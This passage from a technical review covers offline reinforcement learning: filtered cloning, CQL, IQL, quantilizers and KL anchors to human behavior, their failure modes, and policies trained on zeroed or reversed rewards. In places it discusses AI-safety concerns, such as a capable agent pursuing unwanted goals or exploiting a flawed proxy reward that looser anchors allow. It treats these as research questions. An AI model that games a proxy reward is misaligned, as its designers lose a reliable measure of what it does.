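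An offline policy with a respectable average score may still do badly in some episodes. Fujimoto and Gu found that the scores of offline policies varied widely from one episode to the next, whereas policies trained online with TD3 were much more consistent.

### How strictly to filter

The fraction of the data that filtered cloning retains corresponds to a quantilizer's q. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a method that imitates trajectories conditional on their return, and it also tested cloning on several fractions of the data. In the scores below, 100 is the expert's score on the robot tasks and a professional player's score on the two Atari games.

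| Data | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight robot datasets | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Hopper, everything a learning agent tried | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Strict filtering helped the robots but ruined performance on the two Atari games. The Atari experiments used only 1% of another agent's experience, and learning from screen images takes many examples. A small q therefore discards data that the policy needs to learn the task at all, a drawback that Taylor's theorem does not account for. *Decision Transformer* also notes that the best fraction can only be found by trying the resulting policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

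In the same robot comparison, CQL averaged 43.5, well below strict filtering. Kostrikov and colleagues later pointed out that these CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, on which scores are generally lower.

Filtering did best on a task where an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross a second room, and open a door in a third. Random behavior succeeds 3.1% of the time. After 10,000 random attempts, cloning only the successful ones gave a success rate of 95.1%, compared with 1.6% for cloning everything and 13.3% for CQL. A quantilizer with q = 0.031 can make success at most 32 times as likely, and the filtered clone made it 31 times as likely. But with 1,000 attempts, which would include about 31 successes, the filtered clone reached 69.9%.

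### When the reward helps more than good demonstrations

If the demonstrators are already experts, there may be nothing to gain from using the reward. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied this question for tasks where no trajectory earns more than 1. Let S be the number of states, H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task, and C the coefficient of the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they derived the following limits on the shortfall from that policy:

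- cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N
- pessimistic reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H/N) + C × S × H/N

The first term for cloning does not contain N, so more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Suppose there are 1,000 states and a million records, and H = 20. With perfect demonstrations, C is 1, and the limits are 0.02 for cloning and about 0.16 for reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.1, the limit for reinforcement learning rises to 0.17, but the limit for cloning exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

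With C = 1, no algorithm can do substantially better than cloning in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues argue that real tasks are often easier than this. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes and only has to be precise at a narrow doorway. It can learn from rewards which actions are good enough in the open, whereas a clone tries to copy every detail. They also prove that if noisy data cover the states a good policy visits, reinforcement learning's shortfall can grow with √H rather than H. Reinforcement learning on noisy data can then beat a clone trained on the same amount of expert data.

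The experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to open a drawer or move objects before grasping something. The imperfect data, which included failed attempts, came from scripts with some added noise.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
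| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The noisy data helped far more than the switch from cloning to CQL. An agent trained only on expert data can make a small mistake and end up in a state that no demonstration contains. Failed attempts contain such states, and the algorithm learns from the reward which actions to avoid there.

These gains are measured against a clone, which can do much worse than the demonstrator it imitates. A script that counts as an expert at grasping presumably succeeds more than a third of the time. The results therefore show that the reward helps an agent recover a demonstrator's ability from limited data, but not that the agent surpasses the demonstrator.

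CQL also needed careful tuning. Without it, CQL trained on expert data succeeded in 20.8% of attempts at a medium-sized maze, while cloning succeeded in 53.2%. Tuning raised CQL's rate to 55.9% without any extra trials in the environment. On four tasks in which a simulated hand learned from human experts, tuned CQL did better than cloning on two, worse on one, and tied with it at zero on the fourth.

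Offline reinforcement learning has generally done less well on human demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared six algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, using human data of varying quality. Kumar and colleagues list it among the studies that found cloning superior on both expert and imperfect demonstrations. This matters for imitation-anchored agents because their data come from people rather than half-trained robots.

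There is also a conflict between the best data for learning and the best data for a quantilizer. Kumar and colleagues recommend adding noisy attempts, since a correct reward distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones. But each harmful attempt in the data weakens a quantilizer's guarantee. If the reward fails to penalize some of the harm, the noise that makes the policy more capable also gives it more harmful behavior to choose from.

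### Getting a good policy out of good values

Researchers long blamed weak offline results on inaccurate Q-values. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in 15,488 training runs. The team trained Q-values separately from the policy, varied the amount of data for each, and compared three ways of turning the same Q-values into a policy: weighted cloning as in AWR, taking the best of several sampled actions, and following the slope of the Q-values with a cloning penalty, much as TD3+BC does.

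The choice among these three often affected performance more than the method for learning values did. The slope-following method roughly matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. Its advantage varied widely, though, as the averages below show for policies that used IQL's values.

| Tasks | Weighted cloning | Best of several samples | Slope with cloning penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with data from exploratory policies | 85 | 109 | 146 |
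| Six others | 49 | 47 | 52 |

Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted cloning is weak. It can only produce actions between those in the data, whereas the slope-following method can go somewhat beyond them. A few records with very high weights can also dominate training. A weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e², so the policy may learn from only a small part of the log.

The best method here does not cap the density ratio, which is awkward for mild optimization. But a cap seems to lower scores only modestly on ordinary data. Taking the best of several samples, which caps the ratio, scored an average of only 5 points lower on the six other tasks. The large drops came with exploratory data, where good actions are often outside the range of actions in the log.

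Park and colleagues then let trained policies continue learning online and measured how far their actions were from those of near-optimal experts. The distance often hardly changed on states from the data, but it shrank on states the policies themselves visited, and the distance on those visited states was the best predictor of performance. They conclude that current algorithms may already learn about as good a policy as possible for the states in the data and lose most of their performance in unfamiliar states.

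An anchor to logged actions has little to offer in a state that the log does not contain. Park and colleagues found that it helped to collect data with wider coverage, even if the actions in it were worse. They also tried adjusting each action during use:

action ← action + β × slope of Q at that action

This adjustment raised scores on many of the eight tasks without further training. It has no cloning penalty, so it moves the policy further from the data than the anchor did in training. At least on these tasks, an anchor that suits training can be tighter than necessary when the policy acts.

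### Longer tasks

In 2024, Park and colleagues described D4RL's walking tasks as relatively simple and saturated. Their OGBench benchmark offers 85 datasets with harder tasks, some of which require an agent to string together up to 24 separate movements. For each type of task, they tried to include at least one on which the best existing method succeeded only 20–30% of the time.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) then tested whether more data would solve the hardest of these tasks. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four tasks, about 1,000 times as many as usual, and simplified the problem by giving agents exact positions instead of images. They also checked that similar data were enough for the same tasks with fewer objects.

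None of the four standard methods tested, including cloning, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest ones.

Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the length of the tasks, because each Bellman backup can pass on an error from the one before. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock that requires up to 4,096 correct choices in a row. If each backup adds an error of 0.1, the total error can reach about 410 over 4,096 backups. With the same error per backup, covering 64 steps at a time reduces the number of backups to 64 and the total error to at most 6.4. In the experiment, the 64-step version held up better as the lock became longer.

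This diagnosis differs from the 2024 one, but the two are compatible. The later study used much more data and more expressive policies, which reduced the problems of policy extraction and unfamiliar states. Errors that build up over long tasks then became the main obstacle.

Longer backups also have a drawback, because they evaluate each action as if the agent will behave like the log for the next 64 steps. This undervalues actions that help only if the agent does better than the log afterward. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can irreversibly destroy information needed to identify the best behavior. In the key-and-door task, for example, an algorithm trained only on short stretches of behavior may be unable to learn that picking up the key matters.

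SHARSA, the method that scaled best in Park and colleagues' experiments, is milder than most of its competitors. It clones the logged behavior, estimates that behavior's value, and uses the estimates to choose among sampled subgoals. This resembles taking the best of N samples, except that each choice sets a subgoal for many steps. With a subgoal every 50 steps, a 1,000-step task involves 20 choices instead of 1,000, so there are far fewer density ratios to multiply. Greater capability therefore does not always come with a weaker anchor, although SHARSA was not designed to limit hidden harm.

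### Adding new experience

If missing data cause much of the shortfall, some interaction with the environment should help. Kostrikov and colleagues trained three algorithms offline and then gave each a million steps of online experience.

| Algorithm | Six mazes | Three hand tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 18 → 18 | 16 → 34 |
| CQL | 25 → 39 | 11 → 3 |
| IQL | 62 → 79 | 13 → 41 |

IQL improved on every task. In a hand task that involves moving a ball to a target, its score rose from 0 to 31. Other methods did not always improve with new experience. CQL's score fell from 23 to 0 in one maze and from 31 to 10 in a task with a pen.

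IQL kept its weighted cloning during the online phase, so the gain did not require removing the anchor. But the anchor moved as the agent's own experience entered the data. As that experience accumulates, the evidence that the original behavior was harmless applies to less and less of what the agent does.

### Better play that still resembles people

Board games let researchers study how much an anchor limits performance without the problem of missing data, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained models to imitate human players, then searched for better moves while staying close to the imitation. For Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and simultaneous moves, their algorithm, piKL, scores each player's policy by its expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence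 from the imitation model.

The chess and Go experiments used a standard search method that has a similar effect, but with the divergence in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the chosen move matched the human's. The imitation model is on the left, and the pull toward it weakens from left to right.

| Game and players | Imitation | Strong pull | Medium pull | Weak pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
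| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the models slightly more human-like, probably because people also plan ahead and a pure imitation model does this badly. It also made them much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better than that model did. With a weak pull, play was less human-like than the imitation model's in all three rows. For chess players rated 1100, this already happened with a medium pull.

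In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it averaged 32.9% of the points in games against a varied pool of programs, compared with 7.9% for the imitation model. A similar search without the KL penalty averaged 31.3%. Both searches' scores have a standard error of 0.7 points, so the penalty may have helped slightly, and there is no sign that it hurt. An anchor may benefit an agent that plays with others, since following the conventions they expect is useful. The imitation model also limited the search without the penalty, which considered only up to 30 moves per player to which that model gave a high probability.

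It is less certain whether these agents play better than the people they imitate, because Jacob and colleagues did not test them against humans. The strongest chess model imitated players rated 1900–1999 but was hundreds of rating points weaker. Winning 90% of games corresponds to an advantage of about 380 points, so the search may have done little more than close that gap. But the weakest chess models seem to outplay the people they imitate even without search, because always choosing the most likely move averages out individual players' mistakes.

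### How much of the gain a cap would allow

An anchored policy can be clearly better than imitation when the reward is right, but a quantilizer over whole trajectories could capture only some of that gain. Cloning the best tenth of the data gives a rough idea of how much. It achieves 88% of IQL's improvement over cloning all the data on D4RL's walking robots, but only 12% in the mazes.

The difference is mostly due to stitching, which means combining pieces of people's behavior into plans they have never tried. When people sometimes do a whole task well, an agent can improve a lot by imitating their best attempts, and no course of action has to become much more common than it already was. This might be enough for an AI system that drafts reports or adjusts insulin doses. When nobody has completed the task, selecting among whole attempts achieves little, and the agent has to stitch. A cap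 on each step would permit stitched plans, but the evidence that people's behavior is harmless applies to the pieces and may not apply to the combination.

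## How do anchored policies fail when the reward is correct?

An anchor can make a policy worse even when the reward is correct. Most such failures leave the agent incompetent, like a car that drifts off the road. People who worry about powerful AI systems are more concerned about an agent that skillfully pursues something its designers do not want. So it matters which kind of failure an anchor produces, and whether a quantilizer or an imitation-anchored agent would fail the same way.

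### A wrong model of the logged behavior

Most algorithms have to estimate the behavior policy from the log. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drivers who steer around an obstacle, some to the left and some to the right. A bell curve fitted to their steering may average the two directions and send the car into the obstacle.

*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) tested this with 10,000 artificial actions, each a point in a square. The points formed four tight clusters around an empty center. About 99% of them were within 0.15 of the middle of a cluster, but the best-fitting bell curve puts only about 5% of its probability in those areas.

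When the clusters were given different average rewards, TD3+BC failed to settle on the best one. BCQ mostly chose actions near the corners of the square, where there were no data, because its generative model had put too much probability between the clusters. BEAR's choices were close to random. A policy based on a diffusion model found the best cluster.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of generative model on three simulated robots, using data that came half from a partly trained policy and half from an expert one. The average scores show when an accurate model matters most.

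| How the policy uses the model | BCQ's type of model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| BCQ's method, with limited adjustments | 105.1 | 106.0 |
| Following the Q-values, with a cloning penalty | 76.6 | 106.9 |

A better model of the data hardly helped BCQ, which limits how far each action can move from a sampled one, but it helped a lot when only a penalty constrained the policy. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same fix to the penalty itself by comparing the policy with a diffusion model of the data at every step of noise removal.

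A quantilizer would inherit the problem, because its guarantee is relative to the base distribution it actually samples from. If that distribution often drives into obstacles, so may the quantilizer. Taking more samples adds to the risk. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the highest Q-value among N actions sampled from a fitted model. They proved that on average it exceeds the highest Q-value within the real support by at most:

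(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴺ) × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)

Here ε < ½ bounds the model's error in total variation distance. With ε = 0.01, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 3.7 for ten samples and 17.3 for a hundred.

Language models are less prone to averaging because they choose each word from a list and can give "left" and "right" separate probabilities. When averaging does occur, it makes the policy incompetent at pursuing any goal, as when a car averages the two directions and hits the obstacle.

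### Data from people who disagree

Even with an accurate model, an anchor may pull a policy toward several incompatible habits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, call this *constraint conflict*. Their algorithm, AWC, keeps TD3+BC's general approach but changes the action toward which the penalty pulls the policy:

1. It weights each logged action by roughly 1 divided by its squared distance from the policy's current action.
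2. It discards actions whose share of the total weight is below a threshold.
3. It pulls the policy toward the weighted *geometric median* of the rest, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them.

In the earlier example of clinicians split between no change and an increase of 4 units, TD3+BC's penalty pulls the policy toward an increase of 2. If the policy currently raises the dose by 3, AWC gives 90% of the weight to the increase of 4 and pulls the policy toward it. The scores below are averages over three simulated robots.

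| Source of the data | TD3+BC | AWC |
|---|---|---|
| One partly trained policy | 63.8 | 79.5 |
| Everything a learning agent tried | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Half partly trained, half expert | 99.7 | 108.6 |

These results are only weak evidence that conflict was the problem. AWC gained 16 points on data from a single policy, where there should be little conflict, and 9 on the mixture of two policies, though the mixture left less room for improvement. PRDC, an earlier method that also favors nearby logged actions, averaged 90.1 over the nine datasets, almost the same as AWC's 90.3.

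The repair also makes the anchor a weaker safeguard. Suppose 99 clinicians leave the dose unchanged and one raises it by 5 units. If errors in the critic have already moved the policy to an increase of 4.5 units, the record of the 5-unit increase gets 45% of the weight and each of the others gets about 0.55%. With a threshold of 1%, AWC would discard the other 99 records and anchor the policy to the 5-unit increase.

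Vuong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the conflict differently. They start from a method that trains a policy to maximize value while fooling a *discriminator*, a network that tries to tell the policy's actions from logged ones. Fooling it requires the policy to reproduce bad actions as well as good ones. They therefore add a second generator to produce the rest of the data, so that only an equal mixture of the two has to match the log:

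½ × policy + ½ × second generator = logged behavior

The second generator cannot have negative probabilities, so the policy can make an action at most twice as likely as it is in the log. Vuong and colleagues show that the ideal policy doubles the probability of the best action, then the next best, until the total reaches 1. This policy is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.5, although they present it as a support constraint. Giving the policy a share q of the mixture instead of half should produce other quantilizers. Their full algorithm adds further weights to the Q-values and works one step at a time, so it lacks the guarantee for whole trajectories. On mazes with noisy or biased demonstrations, it still outperformed methods that require a policy to match the data.

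A quantilizer avoids constraint conflict because it can drop bad behaviors without penalty. With a KL anchor, always following one of two equally common behaviors gives a KL divergence of only log 2 (about 0.69), however different the two are. The conflict mainly affects anchors that measure the distance between actions or require the policy to reproduce all the data, and it makes the policy overly cautious or mediocre rather than dangerous.

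### The same strength in every state

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* that an anchor should be tighter in some states than in others. They call data *heteroskedastic* when the variety of actions differs greatly between states. In their example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when merging onto a highway, some merge quickly and safely while many hesitate.

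Suppose 10% of drivers merge quickly, which really is better by 1 point. Another 0.1% run the red light, which the critic wrongly scores 3 points above stopping. The table shows the results of applying the KL formula behind AWR at several temperatures, then a quantilizer.

| Rule | Merges quickly | Runs the red light |
|---|---|---|
| KL weighting, temperature 3 | 13% | 0.3% |
| KL weighting, temperature 1 | 23% | 2% |
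| KL weighting, temperature 0.3 | 76% | 96% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100% | 1% |

No temperature works well in both situations. The quantilizer does much better because a cap on the density ratio leaves little freedom where nearly everyone acts alike and much more where behavior varies. It would still run red lights ten times as often as people do.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the logged data, the agent headed for the goal in the hallways but moved almost randomly in the rooms. Policies trained with AWR and CQL got stuck in the rooms because they stayed too close to the random behavior. With weaker anchors, they hit the hallway walls instead.

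They also measured how unevenly a policy departs from its data. Let D(s) be its divergence from the behavior policy in state s, and μ(s) that state's share of the log. Their measure, *differential concentrability*, is:

average over pairs of visited states of [√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂))]²

They prove that when this is large, a given level of safety requires a stronger penalty, which limits how much the policy can improve on the data even with the best setting.

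ReDS, the proposed repair, modifies CQL, which raises the Q-values of all logged actions, including bad ones. ReDS trains a second model to find actions that are common in the log but have low advantages, then lowers their Q-values. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts at the small maze. In larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it helped mainly where the noise in the demonstrations varied most from place to place.

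| Data | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, uneven noise | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Large maze, uneven noise | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased routes | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased routes | 50 | 41 | 45 |

BEAR was designed as a support constraint but scored zero on all four datasets, so the right type of constraint is not enough if the algorithm enforces it badly. Han and colleagues' automatic method only partly addresses this problem, because it enforces its constraint on average over the logged states.

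Imitation-anchored language models usually have one penalty strength for all requests, so they probably have this failure too. A penalty that is too strong makes a policy incompetent, while one that is too weak can make it reliably run red lights. Running red lights looks more like pursuing an unwanted goal, but the cause is a false estimate of the consequences, not a wrong goal.

### Overestimates among familiar actions

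Extrapolation error concerns actions missing from the log, but picking the highest of several noisy estimates overrates logged actions too. If every state has two equally good actions and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, each backup adds a bias of 0.56, which can build up to about 11 when γ = 0.95.

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) call this *iterative error exploitation*. They tested it by holding the anchor fixed and varying how often they optimized the policy. The one-step version estimated the behavior policy's Q-values and improved on that policy once. The multi-step version repeated both steps a few times, and the iterative version alternated between them throughout training. All three had the same type of KL penalty and the same number of settings to choose from.

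| Data for three simulated robots | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Half partly trained, half expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random behavior | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The iterative version often began to learn and then collapsed, and it needed a stronger penalty to stay stable. It did better on random data, where one improvement on a very poor policy achieves little. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend repeated optimization mainly for large datasets with good coverage.

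Optimizing less improved performance across nine robot datasets that exclude purely random behavior. One of the one-step methods, which approximates a quantilizer by taking the best of several actions drawn from a clone, averaged 73.5. The clone averaged 49.3, and choosing the best of several earlier iterative algorithms for each dataset gave an average of 66.3.

Neural networks can make overestimation much worse. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, describe a process they call *self-excitation*. A training step that raises the estimate for one action also raises the estimates for similar actions, which may include the next action used to compute the target. Suppose a step raises the first estimate by 1 and the next action's by 1.2. With γ = 0.95, the target rises by 1.14, so the first estimate ends up 0.14 further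 below its target.

Yue and colleagues used measurements up to step 500 of one training run to predict that the Q-values would become infinite at step 605, which is what happened. That run had no anchor, but the researchers argue that policy constraints that suppress divergence also reduce performance, and that these constraints fail when data are very scarce. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, prevented divergence even with 1% of the usual data.

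A quantilizer that ranks actions by such estimates would also favor overrated ones. But Taylor's theorem covers hidden losses like these, so the expected loss from overestimates is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. KL weighting gives less protection, because larger overestimates shift the policy more. Imitation-anchored language models usually train on their own fresh outputs, so a correct reward exposes many overestimates. Overestimates typically lead to incompetence, as in the training runs that collapsed.

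### States that the log does not cover

Small mistakes add up over a long task. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states in its data, and never returns once it leaves, it has a 37% chance of still being in them after 100 steps and almost no chance after 1,000. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* warns that an offline policy can perform arbitrarily poorly in the real environment because of such shifts away from its data.

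In unfamiliar states, a neural network still outputs an estimate of what people would do, but the log provides no way to check it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that good behavior in new states is impossible to guarantee without further coverage or assumptions about the environment.

One proposed repair continues to train the policy on the states it visits, using fixed Q-values and a KL penalty that keeps it close to the policy learned offline. This improved scores on many tasks. But in an unfamiliar state, the offline policy's behavior is a guess, so staying close to it may not keep the new policy close to how the people in the log would act.

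Quantilizing whole trajectories would help if the base distribution were exact, because the agent would reach rare states at most 1/q times as often as people do, but it would not correct errors in a clone that has already drifted. An imitation-anchored agent working on long tasks has the same problem.

In these experiments, drift made the policies incompetent. But Park and colleagues also improved many policies by adjusting their actions toward higher Q-values during use, which suggests that the value estimates sometimes generalized better than the policies did. If a more capable agent's understanding of its objective generalized better than its imitation of people, it could remain competent where the anchor was no longer informative, which would be harmless if the reward were correct but could be dangerous otherwise.

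### Tuning that relies on the true reward

Researchers usually choose an anchor's strength by running several trained policies in the real environment or its simulator and keeping the best one. Singh and colleagues picked the best version from each training run this way because they knew of no effective offline method. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six settings per algorithm. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a paper on training policies to keep buses evenly spaced, describes such tuning as common practice.

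In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much published results depend on this. For each algorithm, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range. They then repeatedly picked eight of the policies at random and simulated a search for the best one, in which each trial revealed the return from a single episode. The results show how good a policy to expect after a given number of trials.

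None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. For at least one number of trials, ReBRAC was best on five datasets and IQL on four. The three methods that learn a model of the environment never beat behavior cloning outside the walking tasks they were developed for. Jackson and colleagues also report that behavior cloning outperformed all its competitors in an earlier study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, which limited the number of trials.

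More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to *distractor policies*, which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose three good policies always earn 60, while five distractors earn 90 a third of the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 50. After one trial of each, there is an 87% chance that a distractor has the highest observed return.

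The obvious fix is to choose a policy using only the logged data, but methods for estimating a policy's return from such data either have errors that can grow exponentially with the length of the task or have settings of their own that need tuning (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*). The bus study selected policies by their average Q-value, and four of the selected policies kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online, for given limits on holding time. This selection method could easily fail elsewhere, since it favors whichever critic overestimates most.

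*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TOReL, a method that tunes other algorithms without any trials. It worked particularly well with ReBRAC, while a search by trial needed many interactions to find equally good settings. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead tries to adjust the anchor automatically to avoid separate tuning for each dataset.

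Because anchored policies depend on trials, benchmark scores probably overstate what they would achieve on their first real use. A quantilizer also needs a value for q. Taylor's theorem gives a way to choose it without trials, but this requires an estimate of the base distribution's expected harm. If the harm could be catastrophic, it isn't safe to try ever smaller values until something goes wrong.

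When designers can measure the true reward, they can tell from trials that an anchor is too loose, because performance falls. If they can observe only a flawed proxy, the same trials will lead them to choose looser anchors as long as the proxy keeps rising, and they may select a policy that is very good at exploiting the flaw.

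## What do anchored policies do when the reward carries no information or is reversed?

Li and colleagues trained offline algorithms on logs in which they had kept the states and actions but replaced all the rewards. Many of the resulting policies were about as good as policies trained on the true reward, and a few were better. An agent that follows its reward closely should do badly when the reward is wrong.

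### Three wrong rewards

Li and colleagues used three replacements:

- zero at every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 at every step
- the negative of the true reward

They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC is the game between a policy and a critic described earlier, and PSPI is a related method that is also provably pessimistic. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which imitates trajectories conditional on their return. The data came from 15 of D4RL's walking-robot datasets and from 15 tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm performs tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons.

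The most striking results came from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. The negated reward penalizes standing and moving forward, so falling over immediately would be a sensible way for an agent to limit its total penalty. The table shows ATAC's results on data from one partly trained policy.

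| Policy | Score | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Logged behavior | 44.3 | 457 |
| Behavior cloning | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 |
| ATAC, negated reward | 91.5 | 998 |

With each of the three wrong rewards, the trained robot hardly ever fell and scored about twice as high as the policy that generated the data. Imitation can't explain this, since the clone, which was trained only to imitate the data, fell about halfway through an episode on average.

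### Why staying in the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

maximize the return under the logged reward, subject to never leaving the support of the data

This follows from admissibility, the requirement that a policy do well under every reward function consistent with the logged data. The requirement covers everything that happens after an action, as well as the action itself. A behavior-cloned policy may take an action that is common in the data but leads to a state the data doesn't cover. A pessimistic algorithm avoids that action because it assigns worst-case values to whatever follows.

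If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the reward matters little. This is the clearest case of the *positive data bias* mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues call a dataset 1/ε-positively biased for a set of wrong rewards if every policy that solves the constrained problem for any of those rewards has a true return within ε of the best possible. Policies that only nearly solve the problem may have slightly lower returns. With such data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that is within about ε of the best and rarely leaves the data. The remaining error shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

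Stopping data collection whenever things start to go badly is one simple way to create this bias. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and every logged state and action earns at least 0.9. A policy that never leaves the data then averages at least 0.9 per step, whatever reward it was trained on. If it spends 2% of its time outside the data, counting later steps less because of discounting, it still averages at least 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88.

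Data from a deterministic optimal policy also have this property, because following that policy is the only way to stay in the data. It is less obvious that Hopper's data have it, since a mediocre policy produced them. But a fall ends the episode, so longer episodes have higher scores, and in the data from the partly trained policy the score is almost proportional to the length. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*. A policy that stays in the data for 1,000 steps must avoid falling, which in this dataset also means hopping forward reasonably well.

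### A grid with lava

An example shows how an algorithm can learn from the length of an episode. An agent on a five-by-five grid can move forward or turn, and has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns 1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for most other steps. The log contains 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps run out.

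Li and colleagues trained a clone that always takes the most common action, so it walked into the lava and earned a return of −1.19. They also trained PEVI, a pessimistic form of value iteration much like VI-LCB. PEVI earned 0.92, the highest possible return, with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones.

PEVI subtracts β/√n from the value of an action with n records, and gives a very low value to any state with no logged action at that time step. Suppose β = 1, all rewards are zero and ten steps remain. The log contains nothing after the lava, so PEVI values that state at −11. The route to the key has 100 records per step, so its penalty is 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. PEVI therefore prefers the key, with a value of −1, to the lava, with a value of −11. The negated reward gives 1 for touching the lava and −1 for reaching the key, but PEVI still prefers the key because it values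 the key route at about −2 and the lava route at about −11.

The information about the task came from the rule that ended episodes at the lava. If the log had instead covered the 400 failed episodes for all 20 steps, the lava route would have had 400 records per step and a penalty of only 0.05. With zero rewards, PEVI would then have chosen the lava route.

### When the data leave a choice

The wrong rewards did much more damage when a policy could stay in the data in several different ways. These are ATAC's scores on six other D4RL datasets.

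| Data | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, one partly trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, everything a learning agent tried | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Hopper, everything a learning agent tried | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, one partly trained policy | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Cheetah, everything a learning agent tried | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
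| Cheetah, half partly trained, half expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The cheetah is a two-legged robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so its data have no length bias. In most cases, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than behavior cloning. On the mixture of partly trained and expert behavior, they did much worse than cloning.

On Hopper, ATAC scored 17 points higher with the true reward and 43 points lower with the negated reward when trained on the wider data (third row) than on the data from a single partly trained policy reported earlier. Researchers often recommend collecting data that are as varied as possible, and several of the experiments on improvement support this. But Li and colleagues warn that varied data can hurt without a good reward, because they give the agent more bad policies to choose from.

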